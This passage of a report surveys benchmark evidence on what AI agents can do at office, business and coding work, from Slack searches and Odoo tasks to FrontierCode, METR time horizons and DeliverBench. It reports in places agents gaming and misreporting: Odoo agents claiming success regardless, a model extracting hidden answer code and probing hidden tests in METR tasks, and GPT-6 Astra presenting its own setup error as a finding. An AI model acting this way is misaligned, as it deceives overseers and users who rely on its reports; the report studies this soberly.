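The likely reason is that the agents read more of each conversation when they used files. With the special tools, 51% of their actions were searches and 27% were reading. With files, 30% were searches and 59% were reading, so they more often saw the messages before and after a match.

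Accuracy improved much less for the strongest model. GPT-5.4-Mini gained 16 points, but Claude Opus 5.5 gained only one, and its score on finding facts fell from 72% to 67%. Its costs still dropped by 54%. Storing conversations like code therefore makes them cheaper to use, but the accuracy gain may shrink as models improve.

*SlackBench* may understate agents' abilities in some ways and overstate them in others. The main scores come from a medium setting for reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 56% to 68% on a higher one. But academic research teams write a great deal down, and nearly a third of the messages came from machines without substantial human rewriting. A real budget discussion would also include phone calls and private remarks that no search could reach. The agents also only answered questions, so the test doesn't show whether they would have acted sensibly on their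 answers, such as by asking Nancy before changing the experiment.

### A company in one database

If scattered information were the only obstacle, agents should do well in a business that keeps its records in one place. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested this with a fictional company in Odoo, a program for managing sales, stock, purchasing and personnel. The agent could read and change the company's records by writing and running code. It received a login and a few examples of how Odoo organizes data, and had to work out the rest.

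In one task, one customer wanted 40 ergonomic chairs within seven days for at most $12,000, and another wanted 30 within ten days for at most $9,000. The agent had to divide the stock, order parts and schedule production while keeping a profit margin of at least 25% and minimizing purchasing costs. A separate program then compared the company's database with the correct result.

An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, such as creating an order or choosing the cheapest supplier. It did so without full instructions for Odoo, which suggests that skill in exploring a repository carries over to other organized records. Scores fell as Ivanov and colleagues added decisions and constraints. GPT-5 often planned at least as well as Sonnet but made more errors in its commands to Odoo.

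The agents failed in several ways:

- **Careless shortcuts.** A rule allowed purchases only from American suppliers. The database had a field for each supplier's country, but the agent selected companies with words like "American" or "Northern" in their names.
- **Invented facts.** The agent had to discard circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed that they must be in a fridge, searched for a storage place with that name, found none and concluded that the boards were already gone. They were in the warehouse.
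- **Forgotten rules.** One policy required an employee's days off to be consecutive, but the agent scheduled them separately.
- **Unjustified confidence.** The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded.

Ivanov and colleagues attribute the confidence to uneven feedback. Odoo immediately rejects a misspelled field name, but it accepts an order from a foreign supplier. The search for a fridge ran without an error, so the agent took the empty result as information about the boards, when its own assumption was wrong. A firm could program the rule about American suppliers into Odoo, but it would have to do the same for every other rule that matters.

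The experiment covered only 20 scenarios. Its models date from 2025, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. People also found the hardest tasks difficult to work out without a computer. But the uneven feedback comes from the business software, so it would remain even with a better model.

### Can firms record everything?

A firm can argue that scattered knowledge is a temporary problem, because it can record its meetings, keep every message and let agents search the results. Many firms have started. In a July 2026 survey of 500 employed Americans for a law firm, reported in KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings*, 33% said an AI notetaker had been present in their meetings, and another 22% didn't know whether anyone had recorded them.

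Recording can capture skills that people have never written down. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 5,000 customer support workers who received an AI assistant trained on the conversations of successful colleagues. Productivity rose by 15% on average, with the largest gains among novices and less skilled workers. Support is a favorable case because the whole job takes place in recorded conversations and similar problems recur often. The furniture shop, by contrast, negotiates its budget only once a year, partly in unrecorded corridor conversations.

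Recording more also gives an agent more outdated statements to sort through. A transcript of the April call would preserve the finance director's two-minute rule, but the January spreadsheet would still show 300. *Mem++* (2026) reports that memory systems designed for one person's chats do much worse on questions about an organization's records, where many authors contradict one another and the reasons for a decision are spread over several documents. Its own system, which keeps earlier versions instead of overwriting them, outperformed the other memory systems tested.

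*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) reports a small purchasing trial in which a shared memory appeared to help agents follow company policy. The memory held procedures extracted from PDFs and reviewed by people. The trial therefore supports giving agents rules that someone has already written down, which is easier than recovering them from conversation.

### What people never say

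Recording conversations doesn't capture what workers know but never share. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) surveyed 1,039 American workers, and more than 80% reported knowing things about dealing with clients and managing projects that were not in their firm's documents or training materials. *Hivemind* (2026) argues that most such knowledge stays unshared because people are busy, nobody prompts them, and they don't know who could use it.

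If that is right, an agent that asks questions could help more than one that only listens. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives an invented example in which an employee asks a company chatbot about parental leave for adoption. The chatbot doesn't know, so a personnel officer answers by email, and three weeks later a colleague asks the same question. The paper proposes that the agent send the personnel team a short multiple-choice question and store the reply. This works for rules the personnel team is happy to publish, but it would work less well for finding out from the head of marketing how small a budget the department would accept, because an honest answer would weaken the department's bargaining position.

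### What people won't put on record

Workers may also withhold information because the records could help replace them. Cullen and colleagues showed half their participants a video explaining that firms can train AI on data from monitoring employees, and the other half a similar video without that information. Among people with useful work information in private messages or their own AI prompts, those who had seen the explanation were 6.38% less willing to share any of it. The effect is modest, and the draft paper measures only what people said they would do.

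In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals complete a simulated task from their own occupation, such as negotiating a discount or handling a complaint about a manager, and then choose whether their organization could reuse their know-how. Thirty of 31 agreed when human colleagues would use it, compared with 23 of 30 when AI systems would. Those who agreed to AI reuse released their conversations from the task less often than their finished work or written reasoning, even though an agent that has to coordinate people would need the conversations most.

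Ekelhart and colleagues point out that when a team organizes its work through an AI assistant, withholding knowledge may mean giving up the assistant altogether. But a worker can keep using it and save sensitive remarks for a private call.

The law gives managers a reason to do the same. According to beSpacific's *All Those A.I. Note Takers?* (2026), automatic transcripts preserve jokes and quickly corrected statements that minutes would leave out, and opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain these transcripts. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes an American case in which an AI notetaker recorded and circulated allegedly discriminatory remarks made after one participant had left.

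Evidence on how recording changes what people say is weak. ASAE's *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (2026) mentions qualitative studies that suggest a "chilling" effect, and a consultant quoted in Korn Ferry's *Are You Recording This?* believes that people become guarded when they expect someone to read the transcript. By contrast, Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) reports a study by Rebecca Hinds and Read AI, which sells an AI assistant. It found that staff without managerial duties spoke nearly as much as managers in recorded meetings, but this doesn't show how candid they were.

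Even when a firm succeeds in recording what its employees know, it may not need those employees any less. HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial with 316 employees in 42 teams, in which AI customized with the firm's knowledge led colleagues to seek out specialists more. *Creating AI Coworkers*, a randomized trial, tests whether a firm can persuade its employees to pass on more of what they know. Half the employees can earn recognition, career advancement and rights they can take to another employer if they create AI coworkers, while the other half receive no such offer.

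## Which software tasks agents complete

Agents can search, run and test code, which helps them more with some software tasks than with others. In late 2026 they can usually fix a small, well-described bug alone, but they are poor at designing large systems, and people still decide what to build. The table sorts six common tasks, with examples from the furniture shop. "Alone" means the agent does the work up to code review, because a person usually still approves the change.

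| Task | Example | What agents do in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug that someone can reproduce | Labels for invoice orders show the old address | Complete it alone if the fault is in one place |
| Migration (moving code to a new language or system without changing what it does) | Moving the order pages to newer software | Work alone for hours if the old version is available for comparison |
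| Writing tests | Checking that the address cut-off works | Write them quickly, but a person must judge whether they test the right thing |
| Adding a feature | Letting customers change their address | Write most of it under supervision |
| Designing a large system | One order system for the website, warehouse and phone staff | Build parts of it, but plan it badly without experienced guidance |
| Deciding what to build | The address feature or a better product search | Make suggestions, which people mostly have to correct or reject |

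### The evidence for each task

Migrations suit agents because an agent can check the new program against the old one, for example by putting the same order through both and comparing the results. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses agents for migrations that engineers rarely find time for. Its head of research, Silas Alberti, said in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 was the first model he would trust to run overnight. Because this is a customer story from the company that sells the model, it is evidence of what one experienced user delegates, but not of how often the work succeeds.

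Agents also do well without human help when success is measured by a numerical score. Researchers at Berkeley deleted the central piece of code from each of 48 published computer science projects and asked agents to write a better one within five hours, without internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original researchers' code on 28 of the 48 projects (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*).

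Some bug fixes require changes beyond the code mentioned in the request. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a typical trap, in which the request mentions a bug in one part of the code but the same bug also exists in a similar part nearby. An agent that fixes only the first follows the request literally, but customers will still run into the second.

Direct evidence on test writing is more limited. Cognition lists tests that "actually catch bugs" among the things users expect without asking for them. People need to supervise this work mainly because an agent can make the same mistake in the test as in the feature. If the warehouse has moved the address cut-off from packing to label printing, but the agent works from the old rule, it will write both the feature and the test for packing, and the test will pass.

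An agent's success at building features depends heavily on how many local rules it has to discover. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) used ten tasks from companies' private code, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and Specific Labs sells benchmarks of this kind, but the tasks resemble ordinary business software more closely than most public tests do.

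People can get much more out of an agent by supervising it closely. In January 2026, the programmer Perry Metzger and a partner built an online word processor in two days, work they would have expected to take at least two months by hand. Metzger told the New York Times that this required watching the agent closely and creating ways to test its code. *A.I. Isn't Coming for Every White-Collar Job. At Least Not Yet* (Metz, 2026) drew on more than 50 interviews and concluded that the largest applications still need experienced programmers to plan them. The article also describes two Carnegie Mellon studies in which agents produced code faster but reduced code quality, which typically slows a project later. Many AI researchers dismiss those studies because they cover older systems.

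There is some newer evidence against leaving large designs to agents. In October 2026 Cognition still found that models struggle to anticipate the long-term consequences of their changes. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's November figures for its own agents. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. None of these figures measures design alone, but they show that OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the hardest engineering work.

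People also still decide what to build. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A company may have other reasons to keep control, so this alone doesn't show that agents would choose badly. But when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports this result, summarizing MIT Technology Review. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

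### How benchmarks grade code

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a repository and a request, then run tests the agent hasn't seen. SWE-bench Verified, the standard measure until early 2026, took its problems from bug reports in public Python projects. An agent received the code as it stood before a developer fixed the bug. To pass, its version had to satisfy the tests that came with the developer's fix without breaking anything that worked before.

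In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the SWE-bench Verified benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the company's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

Leaked problems can raise a model's score because it may remember the published fix, while faulty tests lower the score by rejecting working code. For example, a hidden test for the address feature might call a function named "update_address", although the request never mentions that name. If the agent names its function "change_address", the test fails even though the website works. A model that passes such a test may have guessed the name or seen the answer, so a higher score near the top of the scale can reflect better memory.

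Even code that passes a fair test can fall short of a project's standards. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers, who run projects and approve changes, rejected half of the pull requests that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They objected to the code's quality and to violations of the project's conventions.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

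Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change, meaning accept it into the project. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June. Grading still includes hidden tests, but it also uses a rubric written by a maintainer, which covers correct behavior, damage to existing functions, cleanliness and the project's conventions (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*).

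For version 2.0, released on October 27, more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task on problems from projects they maintain. The requests are informal and leave out much of what a good developer would infer. The model solutions change 67% more files on average than those in version 1.1, in codebases that are 25% larger.

Some rubric items are blocking criteria, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. For the address feature, a blocking criterion might require invoice orders to use the new address, so that they aren't delivered to the wrong house. Reusing the shop's existing address checker might earn ordinary points.

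These are some of the scores Cognition published in October, with each model at its best setting for reasoning effort:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The best and worst of these models are almost 28 points apart on the new version, compared with about ten on the older one, so the choice of model matters more when the task is large and the request incomplete. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

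The 49.1% score includes partial credit, so it is not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. If all tasks count equally, at least 49.1% of the model's solutions must have met every blocking criterion, because no solution can earn more than 100%. If those solutions earned 85% of the available points on average, about 58% of all solutions would have met every blocking criterion.

The standard may also be higher than the one maintainers usually apply. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and its audits often found subtle faults in the merged change. The developers who wrote those changes might therefore lose points too. Cognition also chose hard tasks, so an agent should do better on routine small repairs.

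### The length of task an agent can finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The agent may finish much faster than the expert. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives each agent six attempts per task and fits a curve to the results.

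If *t* is the human working time and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. Take a horizon of 11.3 hours and, for illustration, b = 0.6. The agent would then succeed at 81% of one-hour tasks and 32% of forty-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 1.1 hours, so someone who needs reliable results should delegate much shorter tasks than the headline figure suggests.

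A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length can succeed consistently at some tasks of that length and fail consistently at others. METR reports that GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where retrying helps.

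The 11.3 hours in the example is METR's (2026) estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models. The estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours and also depends on how METR treats cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it tried to reveal the hidden tests. METR normally counts such attempts as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the estimate above 270 hours.

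Horizons this long are hard to measure because a good estimate needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and the newsletter Understanding AI notes that the interval for its horizon estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

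The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too high or too low. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

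For someone delegating real work, the choice of tasks matters more than these statistical problems. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The human completion times also come from people new to the code, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. A two-hour task might therefore take much less time for the furniture shop's own developer, who already knows where the addresses are.

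*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since the longer horizons were converted from other benchmarks rather than measured by METR. But the direction agrees with METR's results on messy tasks, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones.

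### Who decides what

In benchmarks, agents work alone, but most users guide them along the way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the important decisions in each transcript. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, while execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

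People made about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had around four exchanges, and the agent took about ten actions per instruction.

The same model rated how well each user understood the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating measured knowledge of the task's subject, not programming skill. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python is an expert at the task of building a program to reconcile accounts, because they can state exactly which rules it must follow and notice when it mishandles the end of the month.

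Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved the goal and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject and the user's broad occupation. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject was nearly as useful as mastery.

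In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers scored slightly higher than software engineers, though Anthropic suggests managers may just be more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they wanted.

Knowing the subject probably helps because it supplies what the request leaves out. The head of customer service knows that some customers order gifts, so they would notice at once if a gift's label had the buyer's address. A programmer from another company might read the code that prints the labels and see no problem.

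The link between expertise and success could be partly an artifact, because the model judged both from the same transcript. It treated frequent corrections by the agent as a sign of inexperience, and sessions that go badly may contain more corrections. Many users stop without leaving any evidence of whether the work succeeded, so the low rates of verified success don't mean that most sessions failed. At least partial success was far more common, at 77% for novices and over 90% for users rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterward, and it left out automated sessions, in which people presumably make fewer of the decisions.

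### Finding the other half

Suppose the furniture shop's developer delegates changes that each take four hours by hand, and half of what the agent produces is good enough to merge. That rate is close to the FrontierCode result, though it should be higher for routine changes. The developer doesn't know in advance which half is good, so they have to review every change.

If *r* is the time needed to review a change, *w* the time to write it by hand and *p* the chance that it is good enough, the developer spends on average

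r + (1 − p) × w

hours per change when every rejected one has to be rewritten by hand. Delegation saves time only if r is less than p × w, which here is two hours. A one-hour review brings the average down from four hours to three. A two-hour review removes the saving completely, before counting the price of the agent.

The calculation assumes that the developer notices every fault. Automatic tests find some faults with almost no effort, but the developer has to find the rest. If the developer misses one in ten bad changes, and each later takes 20 hours of refunds and repairs, the average rises from 3 hours to 3.8, which removes nearly all of the saving.

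Sending a faulty change back to the agent often takes less time than rewriting it. If explaining the problem and reading the corrected version take an hour and a half, and the second attempt always works, the average time falls to 1.75 hours. This depends on a reviewer who can tell the agent what is wrong. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found that 15% of those led by experts still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those led by novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

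## How agents do on reports, slides and multi-stage projects

A developer can run tests on an agent's code before reading any of it, but a manager has to read a report or slide deck to judge its quality. In late 2026, agents can draft most kinds of office documents, but people who hold the drafts to the standard they apply to colleagues still send most of them back. Agents have more trouble on projects with many documents that must agree with each other.

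### Single documents

OpenAI's GDPval tests agents on tasks from 44 occupations. A person has already defined each task and gathered the necessary files, and the agent returns a single deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a legal memo. The newest scores come from *GDPval-AA v2.1*, a version of the test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with an Elo rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The ratings are based on comparing models' work in pairs. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the three models are practically level.

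The tasks are fairly short for an agent. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, where a turn is one round of writing something or using a tool.

An Elo rating shows which model does better work, but not how often an employer would accept that work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* is more useful for that because it reports a pass rate as well as a score on 122 professional tasks from 55 branches of industry. The top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4% on average but passes only 45.9% of the tasks.

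In *APEX-Agents*, the agent receives a whole project folder. Teams of experienced bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out 33 client projects for five to ten days each, with one person playing the customer. They sent emails, did research and built spreadsheets, reports and slides, leaving an average of 166 files per project. They then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete from those files alone. In one task, the agent must give a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using a financial model and accounts named in the instructions.

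By that point, people had already talked to the client, settled the assumptions and decided which number mattered. The agent still has to find the right file, but unlike the agents in SlackBench, it can rely on the answer being there.

When the benchmark came out in January 2026, the best agent, running Gemini 3 Flash, met every criterion in 24% of its attempts. Much stronger models have appeared since. Even then, the score understated how well agents would do on ordinary requests, because the task writers had tested their drafts on the agents of the time and made the tasks harder.

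Gemini 3 Flash attempted each task eight times. It succeeded at least once on 36.7% of the tasks and every time on 13.4%. If each attempt had had an independent 24% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks. It failed all eight attempts on 63% of them, so most of its failures were not bad luck, and even a perfect check would have prevented few of them.

Only 58 of the 480 tasks required the agent to create or edit a file, and the rest required a message. The three best agents scored 5% to 7% lower when they had to produce a file.

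### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested agents on complete freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analyses. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the median of the 240 projects took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents received the client's written brief and every file the work required. The test excluded projects that needed direct contact with a client, so agents never had to ask anyone to clarify the brief.

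Three trained reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted. In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Those results don't cover the models released in the autumn, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

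Some of the increase comes from a better setup. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project on model use, while Fable 5 could spend $150. It also had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized each draft as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety added this critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. An employer could provide the same setup, so the higher figure is a fair measure of what agents can do, but it overstates how much the models improved.

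On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, which fits software fairly well. In the Remote Labor Index projects, agents could produce in minutes digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A manager can't use the length of a job to guess whether an agent can do it.

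The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human reviewers with a model. It adjusted the model until it accepted about 3% of older agents' projects, the same rate as people, and then used it to judge newer agents' work. The model accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so at most about 35% of the projects the model accepted were also accepted by people.

One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, rendered from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a malformed 3D model that didn't match it. A reviewer has to open the model in the right program to find these flaws, and the automatic judge couldn't reliably operate such programs. The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so a judge like this can track progress even when it accepts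 far too many projects.

### Slides

Tests of office work rarely require agents to create or edit slides. *APEX-Agents* has five tasks that require a new presentation and one that requires changes to an existing one. Much of the evidence therefore comes from tests of individual slide elements, and it differs between charts, layout and text.

Agents are best at simple charts. The research group Epoch AI tests agents on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say they removed a basic chart task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates making such charts in its daily work.

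Layout is harder than plotting a basic chart. When Hong and colleagues asked the same model to design a graphic, and gave it many examples of Epoch's style, it crammed in too much information for readers to take in. An Epoch designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart. Layout is probably harder because the designer has to decide which numbers to leave out, while a basic chart plots numbers somebody has already chosen. For the weekend phone line, an agent could easily chart Saturday calls by hour. But it might then add weekday calls, overtime costs and last year's figures to the same slide, and the finance director would have to search for the number that matters.

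Evidence on the text of slides is weak. *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio, describes one person's comparison of the two models on slide decks in a company's style, sales copy and taxes. In that comparison, Fable 5.1 tended to produce more detailed work that anticipated readers' questions. That detail is useful in a report but could clutter a slide.

Operating the software is becoming less of an obstacle for agents. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of work in ordinary computer programs, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. None of these tests measures whether a slide persuades its audience.

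### Why a score of 65% is a rejection

Epoch AI's tests are smaller than the public benchmarks, but the graders know what they would accept from a colleague. In the first, *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho tried to give agents several regular work tasks. The agents failed at all of them, though Ho expected that to change before the end of the decade.

In the larger October test, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help. Epoch's staff had chosen the tasks and decided in advance what a good result would contain.

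Work by Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

Suppose the proposal for the weekend phone line has to meet 20 requirements, and an agent's draft meets 13 of them, or 65%. The sums are correct, the structure is clear and the draft fits on two pages. But it uses the January figure of 300 Saturday calls instead of the corrected 220, and it overlooks the finance director's rule about calls shorter than two minutes. Either mistake could get the proposal rejected. Nobody has marked the seven failures, so the head of customer service has to check all 20 requirements to find them.

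As with code, the draft can still save time if checking and fixing it is quicker than writing it from scratch. But someone who knows the subject has to check it, so the firm still needs that person.

The 65% of items that agents meet may be the easy ones, so the score doesn't mean that agents are about two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, which a reader who saw only the finished report might have believed.

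Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Mantell and Stewart add that models with downloadable weights struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models did meet Epoch's contractor standard when they analyzed a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

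If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, Anthropic's best result rose by 17 points in under a month. No agent fully completed a task, partly because Epoch dropped the chart task once a model could do it, leaving only tasks that agents still fail. A test that kept every task would show agents doing some of the work and staff still doing most of it.

### Whole projects

Consultants and lawyers usually deliver more than one document for a project. In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could take a project from the client's first brief to the final package. They worked with 13 specialists to rebuild 11 real projects that had lasted weeks or months. The projects include refinancing a company, auditing computer systems, drafting contracts, reporting on drug safety and redesigning a home.

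In each project, the agent starts with a brief and some files and works through 6 to 21 subtasks, with 150 subtasks across all projects. It keeps the same workspace throughout and has to build on its own earlier documents, including any mistakes in them. About 64% of the input files arrive after the project has begun. At certain points, a simulated client or reviewer comments on the agent's submissions and answers its questions. The refinancing project, for example, moves from examining the company to setting loan terms, then to a financial model and discussions with lenders, so an early error can end up in the loan documents.

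Human specialists still did much of the organizing. They divided each project into steps, wrote the instructions, specified the required documents and decided when new material would arrive.

Liu and colleagues tested seven agents, which ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. They did not test Claude Opus 5.5, any Claude Fable model, GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so the scores probably understate what the best agents can do now.

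Opus 5 had the highest average score for the final package, 65.0 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 63.7. Opus 5 scored at least 90 points on half of the subtasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 36%. GPT-5.6 Sol took about two hours per project, compared with ten and a half for Opus 5.

All seven agents scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final package than on the individual steps. In a financial investigation of a company, Opus 5 averaged 88.4 on the steps but scored 54.6 on the final package. Its work looked good at nearly every stage, so a manager who approved each step would have had little warning of the weak result.

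Inspecting the files showed where the packages went wrong. In these four cases, the agent had recorded the new information in one place but not in another:

| Project and model | What the agent updated | What it left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Computer systems audit, GPT-5.6 Sol | The summary says that nobody has verified whether the records are complete | A detailed workpaper still describes the sample as complete |
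| Financial investigation, GLM 5.2 | A change note gives the corrected payment of 42.5 million yuan | The schedule used for the calculations still contains 48.4 million |
| Data delivery, Gemini 3.8 Flash | The closing memo confirms that certain data have arrived | The task list still gives the missing data as the reason for the delay |
| Home redesign, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | The new requirements replace a dressing table with a chest of drawers | The list of decisions still includes keeping the dressing table |

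This was common in the audit project. All seven agents directly addressed the several problems a reviewer raised, but only four carried the changes into the other affected documents, as required, and only one left a trail that a reader could follow between the files. Although each agent worked alone, these are coordination failures in Malone and Crowston's sense because they concern dependencies between activities.

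Agents were also better at covering everything the client had asked for than at making it usable. The seven systems averaged 75.8 for completeness and 54.4 for usability. A client who checked the package against a list of required files could easily overestimate its quality.

The gap between the step scores and the final scores reflects differences in grading as well as accumulated errors. The final grading reused only 1,150 of the 3,828 step criteria and added 485 new ones, about whether the files were consistent with each other and whether the client could act on the package. A serious enough failure also reduced the whole score to zero. The grader was a model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which agreed with specialists on 93% of 478 decisions. All of those decisions were about GPT-5.6 Sol's work, so Luna's accuracy in grading the other agents is less certain.

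### Fifteen steps at 90%

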